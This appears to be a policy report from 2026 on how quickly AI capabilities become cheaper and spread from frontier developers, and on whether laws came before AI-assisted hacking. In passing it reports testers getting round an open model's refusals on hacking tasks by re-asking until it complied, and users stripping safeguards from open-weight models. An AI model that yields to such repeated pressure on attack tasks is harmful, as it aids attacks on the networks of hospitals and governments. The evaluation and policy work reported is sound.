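The early studies picked a test score and looked for the least compute anyone had used to reach it. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that developers in 2019 needed 44 times less compute than in 2012 to match AlexNet, an image classifier, which is a 1.7-fold fall per year. Researchers who extended the analysis to 2022 found that the compute needed had halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold fall per year. For language models, a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI estimated a halving time of eight months, which is the 2.8-fold yearly rate used above.

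Actual prices fell at a similar pace. The drop from $1,000 to $5 on ImageNet works out to a 3.8-fold decrease per year, which includes the effect of cheaper hardware. In 2022 the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the 2020 price, a 3.2-fold decrease per year.

A single test no longer works well for comparing models' capabilities, because new models soon get nearly everything right. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score rises from 0 to 100% along an S-shaped curve as the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty increases. A weak model and a strong one may have no test in common, but other models that took both sets of tests link them, so all the models can be placed on one scale.

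The next step was to separate the contribution of compute from that of better methods. Ho and colleagues wrote capability as

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *q*

where *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *q* (their notation differs) is the quality of the training method, including the data. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same method, in three generations of its Llama family. The average was 0.168. Given that value, *q* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

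The weak point is *k*, which rests on only twelve models. The estimated gains are fivefold and fourfold a year for the first two Llama generations but twentyfold for Llama 3.1, which Ho and colleagues themselves find suspicious. With statistical error included, the estimates range from no gain to fiftyfold, so the million-dollar developer could wait anywhere from 13 years to 13 months.

Ho and colleagues also tried other methods. The last column below shows how long a hundredfold fall in cost would take under each result, assuming hardware still doubles every two years.

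| Method | Algorithmic gain per year | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| *k* from all models, progress among the most capable | 2.7-fold | 3.4 years |
| *k* from all models, progress among the most efficient | 3.5-fold | 2.9 years |
| Main method, but including distilled models | 5-fold | 2.4 years |
| Main method | 6-fold | 2.2 years |
| Main method, progress among the most efficient | 9-fold | 1.8 years |
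| Direct comparison of similarly capable models (median) | 10-fold | 1.7 years |
| Regression on compute and release date | 20-fold | 1.4 years |

The estimated gains differ by a factor of seven, but the waits differ by a factor of only about two and a half. Every estimation method has flaws. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so estimates of *k* from all models come out too high and make progress look slower than it was. Direct comparisons depend on a handful of releases. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Treating that difference as one month's progress would imply that efficiency rises by an implausible factor of 5¹² a year.

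These rates also leave out the cost of running a model. Part of the recent gain came from "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering and so use far more inference compute. A small developer may be able to train such a model some time before it can afford to run the model on a large scale.

### Did progress speed up in 2026?

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. It tested them all on the same sample of its own code. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after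 that, roughly seven times faster.

This does not mean that the cost of a given capability now falls seven times faster. Loss goes down when a company finds better methods, but also when it uses more compute, and using more compute for the next model does not make the previous one cheaper to copy. On LessWrong, gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once, with two years of accumulated research and plenty of unused computing power. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, the curve is steep partly because of this backlog and should flatten again. gw treats this as the default explanation without claiming certainty, and it fits the timing well.

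Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers train a model by rewarding good results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. The new data are a reason to expect the next capabilities sooner, but they are much weaker evidence about how soon a small developer can reproduce the existing ones.

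### Do small developers get the average gain?

The main objection to a wait of two or three years is that the average rate comes mostly from large models. Many improvements in method help little, or even do harm, until a developer trains on a large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only a few parts of a large network work on each word. It might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in one of 10²⁵. If a company adopts the method and then greatly enlarges its training runs, researchers who look back will credit the method with a fourfold gain, even though a developer who kept its runs small gained only 10%.

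The most thorough test of this idea is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). They tried to reproduce in small models the 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 found by a 2024 study led by Ho. To do this, they removed newer methods and measured how much extra compute the model then needed. Together, the methods they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. The total stayed below a hundredfold even with generous allowances from other studies for improvements they could not test.

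They then trained models of several sizes to see which gains grow with scale. Most did not, but one large exception was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The transformer's advantage was about 8-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one. A second exception, which they worked out mathematically, was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. Extending these trends to about 10²² FLOP, the typical training run of a notable model in 2023, gave a total gain of 3,360-fold, and the two exceptions made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. This extrapolates a long way from very small models, and the result is sensitive to how well they tuned the LSTMs, but it explains most of the gap with a mechanism they could observe directly.

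Some improvements help even small developers. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models with various improvements switched on or off. A package of three methods that they expected to help at any scale made the smaller model, with 50 million parameters, about 3.5 times as efficient, but the larger one, with 110 million, only 1.8 times as efficient. Sparse attention, which saves work by letting each word draw on only some of the earlier ones, roughly halved efficiency in the smaller model and made little difference in the larger one. Both models are tiny by current standards, so the experiment can show that some methods work without much compute, but it gives little evidence of how gains change up to the scale of a commercial model.

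Data may matter more to small developers than better network designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) collected openly published training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on many combinations of them, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest scale, better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient, while better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. In 2019 the standard public dataset was made up of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 developers could download far larger collections of pages that a trained filter had selected as the most useful.

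The two gains were mostly independent, so they combine to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Any small developer could have achieved this, because everything in the experiment was public. Patel and Han caution that careful data selection probably helps large models less, since they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. But better model designs probably matter more for large models than the 3.7-fold figure implies, because many of those designs made very large training runs possible.

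The table converts these results into yearly rates and waits for a hundredfold fall in cost, again with hardware doubling every two years.

| Source of the rate | Scale of training | Period | Algorithmic gain per year | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | about 10¹⁵ FLOP | 2012–2023 | 1.5-fold | 6.2 years |
| Patel and Han | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold | 4.7 years |
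| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | about 10²² FLOP | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | leading models | mostly since 2023 | 6-fold | 2.2 years |

The objection holds for hobbyists and most university groups, but not for a developer with $1 million. Training GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP and cost up to $100 million, so $1 million would buy about 10²³ FLOP at the same price. That is ten thousand times the compute of Patel and Han's largest run and several times the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues reach their 3,360-fold total. Such a developer would have had nearly all the benefit of the transformer, so the first two waits in the table are too long for it.

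It is harder to say whether 4.2 or 2.2 years is closer. The rows differ in period as well as scale, and Gundlach and colleagues leave out everything since 2023, including the advances in reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether gains depend on scale and assumed that they do not. Davidson expects this assumption to cause little distortion when a company compares each year's model with the last, because its compute grows only a fewfold in a year. A range of two to four years seems reasonable for the million-dollar developer, with the lower half more likely if progress since 2023 continues.

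Gundlach and colleagues also conclude that progress comes in jumps. On the same logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the gains they reconstructed, while most other inventions improved efficiency by less than half. An average rate can therefore mislead a government that plans by it. Costs may fall slowly for several years and then drop sharply after one discovery, while legislators are still working on a law that they seemed to have started early enough.

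### Methods that leading companies keep secret

Small developers can also miss out on falling costs because they do not know the best methods. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in detail in 2019, but published almost nothing similar about GPT-4 in 2023. According to Pilz and colleagues, new methods now spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change companies. Some leading developers also design their own chips and probably pay less to use them than outsiders do.

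The formula can include a delay of this kind. Suppose outsiders' methods are always *s* years behind those of the leaders, and methods improve by a factor *a* each year. A model that costs the leader *C* would then cost an outsider *C* × *a*ˢ on the same day, and the wait becomes

*t* = (ln(*C*/*B*) + *s* × ln(*a*)) / ln(*g*)

If costs fall sixfold a year and outsiders' methods are one year behind, a developer with $1 million waits 3.0 years instead of 2.2. A year of secrecy adds only about ten months because hardware gets cheaper in the meantime. If outsiders' methods also improve more slowly than the leaders', the delay grows each year.

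Secrecy works only until another developer has the same idea or a better one, and that developer need not have a huge budget. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million hours of chip time. Meta had used 30.8 million hours, on better chips, for a version of Llama 3.1 that performed about as well or worse. Sanderson and colleagues note that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, and the difference in chip time has several causes. DeepSeek described its methods in a public report, so other developers did not have to rediscover them.

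## How capabilities reach people who did not develop them

A developer with $1 million may have to wait two to four years before it can afford to train a model as good as today's best. Most people get the capability much sooner by using a model someone else has trained. They can pay for access, download an open-weight model, distil a stronger one, steal its weights (its learned parameters) or run a smaller model at home.

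### What each route requires

Customers who pay for access need an account and an internet connection, but no special hardware. The company can watch for misuse, ban a user, withdraw the model or restrict particular abilities. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before they can use the models that are best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article from August 2026.

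With an open-weight release, the developer permanently gives up these controls. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can also remove the safeguards built into the model. AISI tested two open-weight models in July 2026. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, the testers asked again until it complied.

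Recipients of an open-weight model still need hardware to run it, and the best models are too large for a home computer. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026, has 320 billion parameters. Even compressed to about half a byte each, they would fill the memory of more than five of the most powerful gaming cards. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the previous version on data-centre chips, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). People without such chips can rent them or pay a hosting company to run the model. If a host cuts off a customer, the customer can go to another.

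Distillation requires many outputs from a stronger model, another model to train on them and some computing power. In January 2025 DeepSeek used outputs from its large R1 model to train a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. According to data collected by Epoch AI, the resulting model scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 47% for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size and generation. A company can close accounts that it suspects of harvesting outputs, but it can't take back the outputs already collected.

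Outsiders can rarely tell how much a follower's progress depends on distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They did not prove it, and Z.ai did not comment. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article about the next version, says the simplest assumption is that Z.ai, which has been building these models since 2021, is very good at its work. Both explanations could be partly right. Blocking distillation would slow Z.ai down a lot if its progress depends on distillation, but very little if it comes from the company's own skill.

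To steal a model, a thief has to break into the developer's network or recruit an employee, copy the model's weights (a very large file) unnoticed, and then find chips and engineers to run it. This suits an intelligence service better than a small criminal gang. But theft could be faster than any lawful route, because companies often hold a finished model for months before releasing it. OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after training it, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The developer cannot withdraw a stolen copy. A thief who wants an advantage has reason to keep the copy private, but leaks can spread much further. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving its LLaMA model to approved researchers, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan.

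People can run smaller models without a data centre. In August 2025 Epoch AI calculated that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500, could run a model with up to about 40 billion compressed parameters while processing a text of 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It then compared the trend in scores for the best open models within that size limit with the trend for the best models of any size. On average, the small models were 6 to 7 months behind on two tests of knowledge and reasoning and on a combined index, and 12 months behind on LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers.

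The real lag may be somewhat longer, because small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks. They also have trouble with long answers. Some reasoning models average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would take about 15 GiB of memory and leave room for only about 25 billion parameters. Still, a model on a home computer is the hardest kind to control, because there is no account to close and no host to contact.

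### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a plausible range of about one to just over five months. It placed all models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measured how long open models took to reach each score after closed models had. On that scale, the gap averaged 7 points. The lag varied a lot. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

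In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models lagged the leading closed models by four months and 8 index points. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it identified the best open model available and the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. To allow for noise in the scores, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the data, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in as few as 5% of the recalculations. Under a stricter test, which required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag was six months.

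The 8-point gap in scores supports the longer estimate. The top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. A government that wants a rule in force before open models could plausibly match a dangerous closed one should still plan for a lag of four months.

The lag was similar in the autumn. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap on the same index at 5 points on 1 September, or just over four months at the usual pace. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but the scores come from Epoch. On 3 December, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

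Some forecasts had open models catching up with closed ones by now. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on one popular index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not take this date very seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open models caught up with each era's first closed model in about half the time they had needed in the previous era. Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and they chose both the models and the benchmarks. A stable lag of three to six months on public tests fits the evidence better.

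### Looking back and looking forward

Each of these lags can mean two things. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the best closed models reached the level open models have now. The forward-looking gap is how long open models will take to match today's best closed model. *how far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the difference with OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, which matched several of its scores on 20 January 2025.

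On those scores, the forward-looking gap in September 2024 was 4.3 months, but nobody could know that until R1 appeared in January 2025. The backward-looking gap was then also 4.3 months. By that time OpenAI had released the full o1 and announced o3, and nobody could tell from R1's release when open models would match them. The gap also depends on the test used. On the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues combined, open models took 8.5 months to catch up with o1-preview, and did so only with an updated R1 in May 2025.

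The diffusion lag *L* in the timing test is a forward-looking gap, whereas most published figures are backward-looking. The two are close when progress is steady. After a sudden jump at the frontier, the backward-looking figure is likely to be too low, because the average excludes any gap that no open model has closed yet.

A jump of this kind came in April 2026, when AISI found that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest gains in hacking ability since its testing began. In June, the open model GLM-5.2 matched February's closed models on AISI's short cyber tasks, a lag of four months, but it remained far behind the April models. On ExploitBench, which tests how powerful an exploit a model can build from a known flaw, CAISI measured 21% for GLM-5.2, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its result for GLM-5.2 did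 not predict when open models would repeat the April gains.

### Reasons to expect a longer or shorter lag

Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, deliberately or because the questions end up in the training data. *how far behind are open models* checked for this with 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private. For each score threshold, the post counts the months between the first closed model to cross it and the first open one. Open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, and both lags had grown since January 2025.

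Part of that difference may be an artefact of testing. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through outside hosts, whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and confirming that it could reproduce some of the developer's published results. Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but on an unpublished test of translating programs between languages, CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8. Even the older Opus 4.6 did significantly better. Benchmark tuning therefore seems to be a real effect, at least in software.

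Unreleased models also make the lag look shorter than it is. Published figures usually measure the lag from a closed model's release, while *L* starts when the first system exists. Counting from then would add seven months for GPT-4. The extra time helps lawmakers only if the developer tells them about the model before release. If they first hear of it on release day, *D* is also seven months, and *L* − *D* equals the published lag.

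The lag also depends on the subject being tested. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combined several hacking tests into one index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a spatial reasoning test in which models answer questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Mozilla used data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human.

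| What the test measures | Source | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | AISI, July 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed | Mozilla, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Hacking, combined index | Barry, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks | AISI, July 2026 | just under 7 months |
| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI, September 2026 | about 7 months |

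The lag can disappear for a narrow skill. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% in August 2026 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws, and beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It still trailed both companies' models on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws. Z.ai ran these public tests itself, so the results may overstate the model's ability. If they are accurate, lawmakers had no lag left in which to write a rule about finding flaws, though they still had some time for a rule about exploiting them.

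### The price of using a capability

A capability also spreads as it gets cheaper to use, even if no new group gains access. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, the price of matching GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, which is about 19-fold a year. Training costs fell only about four- to eightfold a year by the estimates in the previous section.

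In a newer comparison, AISI took hacking tasks that an older closed model and a comparable open model both solved every time, and calculated the cost of solving them at the developers' advertised prices.

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open model | Cost per task | Time between releases | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | 4 months | 2.5-fold |
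| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | 5 months | 45-fold |

With $1,000, someone could attempt such a task 80 times with Opus 4.5 and more than 3,500 times with V4-Pro. That difference matters a lot to an attacker who wants to try thousands of targets and needs to succeed against only a few.

The two rows differ too much for either to be read as a general rate. Advertised prices depend on how much profit a company wants, and tasks that both models always solve are the easier ones. In a simulated attack on a company network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model than Opus, so its low price did not come with the same performance there. Prices seem to fall fastest for tasks that models have been able to do for some time.

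### Having a model and being able to use it

Diffusion may be slow even when anyone can download a model, because an organisation still has to connect the model to its own data and software, train staff and find out where it makes mistakes. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, which caused a stir in January 2025. This is surely an exaggeration, but they think open models became widely useful only in the summer of 2026, about a year and a half later. They still preferred Anthropic's Fable 5 for daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better tools around it, although the open Kimi K3 may score higher on their own tests.

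People can adopt open models quickly once the models are good enough. By August 2026 a single hosting company, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That was twice the volume OpenAI's developer interface was handling at the end of March.

Attackers need skill too. Taking over one of AISI's simulated networks, which has about 20 machines, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps on average and then stalled. An expert might have carried on by hand from there, but a novice would have been stuck. The simulation also had no defenders, so taking over a real network would require more skill. But some harmful tasks require much less. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, before users had received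 the fixes, for about $1,000 each.

The time needed to learn and adapt may therefore protect the public less than it seems. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, argues that attackers move faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. If most organisations take two years to make good use of a model and a few gangs take a week, average adoption figures will make the danger seem more distant than it is. The slow adopters include hospitals that could have used the same model to find their own flaws before the gangs did.

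Equipment matters more in biology than in hacking. GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biological questions more readily than the American models that CAISI tested, but someone who wants to make a pathogen still needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill, which a downloaded model doesn't provide. Even if open models lag closed ones by ten months, the top of the range on private benchmarks, that is less than the 12 months California needed for SB 53 alone. A law begun on the day a closed model is released could therefore be unfinished when an open model catches up, but the months or years of laboratory work could provide the extra time. Hacking leaves much less extra time because attackers may already have everything else they need.

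## AI-assisted hacking in 2026: did the rules come first?

AI-assisted hacking has unusually clear dates, so it can be used to test whether rules arrived before the risk. In April 2026 the UK's AISI found that a model could take over a simulated company network without human help. By the autumn, British and American officials were reporting AI-assisted attacks on real networks. Laws on hacking and on AI developers were already in force by then but did not prevent the attacks, and slow lawmaking is only part of the explanation.

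### From a withheld model to an open one

Officials predicted well before 2026 that AI would help hackers. In May 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency, forecast that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known flaws. It expected more attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes.

No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It was also the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated takeover of a company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. AISI concluded that the model could find and exploit flaws on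 its own if someone told it to and gave it access to a network. But the model faced no defenders and was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result is little evidence of how it would perform against well-defended networks.

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but held it back from general release, instead giving access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The company warned that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely. Its staff and some partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, so the capability existed by March at the latest.

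It is harder to say when other people got the same capability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics who said that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI launched the same spring, matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. GPT-5.5 did score clearly lower than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. If the sceptics are right, people outside Anthropic's group of partners could use a comparable model almost at once, though with OpenAI's safeguards in place.

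The open-weight model GLM-5.2 came out in June, and Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, followed that summer. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack, but The Decoder described it as still well behind the leading American systems. In November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first open-weight model at the level of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June as a modest improvement on Mythos Preview. AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security than its earlier ones. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42.

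### A rise that officials noticed late

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, in a blog post called *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were using software originally written for security testers, which uses an AI model to automate much of the work. They ran it on cheap open models or on commercial models, with access bought from illegal resellers. One of these programs was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October.

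The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned on 5 December that campaigns had been hitting several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. (An executive order requires the bureau to call AI "super intelligence".) The FBI did not say how many incidents there had been. The US cyber security agency CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

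Companies in Japan must report a breach of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. The table uses the commission's published counts, as reported in Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

| Period | Breaches reported | Per day |
|---|---|---|
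| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to September 2026 | 1,264 | 6.9 |
| September 2026 alone | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate of reported breaches in early October was five times September's and fifteen times that of the previous fiscal year. It is uncertain how much of the increase is due to AI. *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches "are thought" to involve AI tools. A single attack on a cloud provider can also lead many of its customers to file reports, so the number of separate attacks may have risen less than the number of reports. But the figures leave out financial and telecommunications companies, so the full total is higher.

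The starting date is uncertain too. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Experts still had not seen one on 3 November, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise to September. An FBI alert of 13 November had traced malicious use of one attack program to at least August, according to ThreatRoundup's second-hand account, *FBI* (2026).

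These statements are compatible if victims need weeks to discover a breach and agencies need more weeks to compile the reports. In that case, the rise began between August and October, and the NCSC recognised it about two months after it started. Lawmakers who wait for an agency to confirm that attacks are rising are delayed by those months too.

### The dates and the test

The next table sets the rules beside the models and the attacks.

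| Date | Models and attacks | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | | The UK's Computer Misuse Act makes hacking a crime |
| May 2025 | NCSC forecasts more attacks on unpatched systems | |
| August 2025 | | EU duties for general-purpose models begin |
| November 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5 | |
| January 2026 | | California's SB 53 takes effect |
| February 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 | |
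| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and withholds it from general release | |
| June 2026 | Open-weight GLM-5.2 roughly matches Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | US government issues an order |
| August 2026 | Earliest reported misuse of one attack program | European Commission can fine model developers |
| September 2026 | Marked rise in attacks begins, by the NCSC's dating | |
| October 2026 | Japan receives 830 breach reports in 16 days | |
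| November 2026 | Open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Mythos 5 | |
| December 2026 | FBI warns of campaigns since at least October | Frontier developers must have hired safety auditors by the 31st |

Attacks rose five months after Mythos Preview, but an open-weight model of about the same strength was not available until seven months after it. The first attackers must therefore have used either weaker open models or resold access to closed ones. Weaker models were probably enough for much of what happened, since the NCSC found that the attack programs gave a typical attacker no new capability. The programs made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

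The capability that mattered may therefore have existed before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks and Opus 4.5 on the simulated networks, so those two Opus models are also possible starting points.

| Level of capability | First closed model | Comparable open model | Months to open model | Months to rise in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | June 2026 | 7 | 10 |
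| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 | 7 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | November 2026 | 7 | 5 |

The intervals in the last row could be too short or too long. Mythos Preview existed some weeks before its announcement, which lengthens both intervals. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a model slightly better than Mythos Preview, so an open model may have reached Mythos Preview's level before November. If the summer's Kimi K3 already counts as reaching that level, the lag was only about four months.

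Each of these intervals is shorter than the 12 months California needed for SB 53 alone, the shortest rule delay measured so far. At that pace, a legislature that started work on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview would have finished a year later.

| Pace of lawmaking | First duty applies | Months after the rise in attacks | Months after the open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 alone (12 months) | April 2027 | 7 | 5 |
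| New York's RAISE Act (22 months) | February 2028 | 17 | 15 |
| SB 53 counted from SB 1047 (23 months) | March 2028 | 18 | 16 |
| EU, general-purpose models (51 months) | July 2030 | 46 | 44 |

Even if the clock starts with Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the fastest law would have come two months after the September rise. A law passed in response to the first capable model would have been too late on any reading of the dates.

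Acting on a forecast would have given lawmakers more time. The NCSC published its forecast in May 2025, 16 months before the attacks rose. If work had started then, a law that moved as quickly as SB 53 would have been in force four months before the rise, and one that took 22 months would have been six months late. For a law that took two years, lawmakers would have had to start by the autumn of 2024. California's legislators had recognized the risk by then and covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, among other harms, in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed.

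### What the existing rules could reach

Computer-crime laws came decades before AI-assisted hacking. The UK's Computer Misuse Act prohibits unauthorised access whatever tool the intruder uses, and American and Japanese law has similar prohibitions. Because these laws govern the attacker and apply directly to the harm, no legislature needed to write a new offence for hacking with AI. They are hard to enforce, however, and do little to deter people whom the police cannot identify or who work for their own government. The FBI announced no arrests or charges with its December warning and did not identify anyone responsible, according to Skinner. In an earlier alert, it said that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of the programs.

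SB 53, which governs AI developers, had been in force for eight months when the attacks rose, but it addresses catastrophes. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight and a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Few data breaches come close to either the casualty or the damage threshold. ThreatRoundup relays that people still chose the targets and supervised the work in the attacks the FBI described, so most would fall outside the definition even if the damage were large. Anthropic also made its own decision to withhold Mythos Preview, which the law did not require.

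The EU's duties address the problem more directly. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the accompanying code of practice lists offensive hacking among them. The duties cover open-weight models of this class and Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU. The Commission gained the power to fine developers three months before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the first open model at the level of Mythos 5. The rule therefore came in time, but the model was still released without safeguards that hindered AISI's tests.

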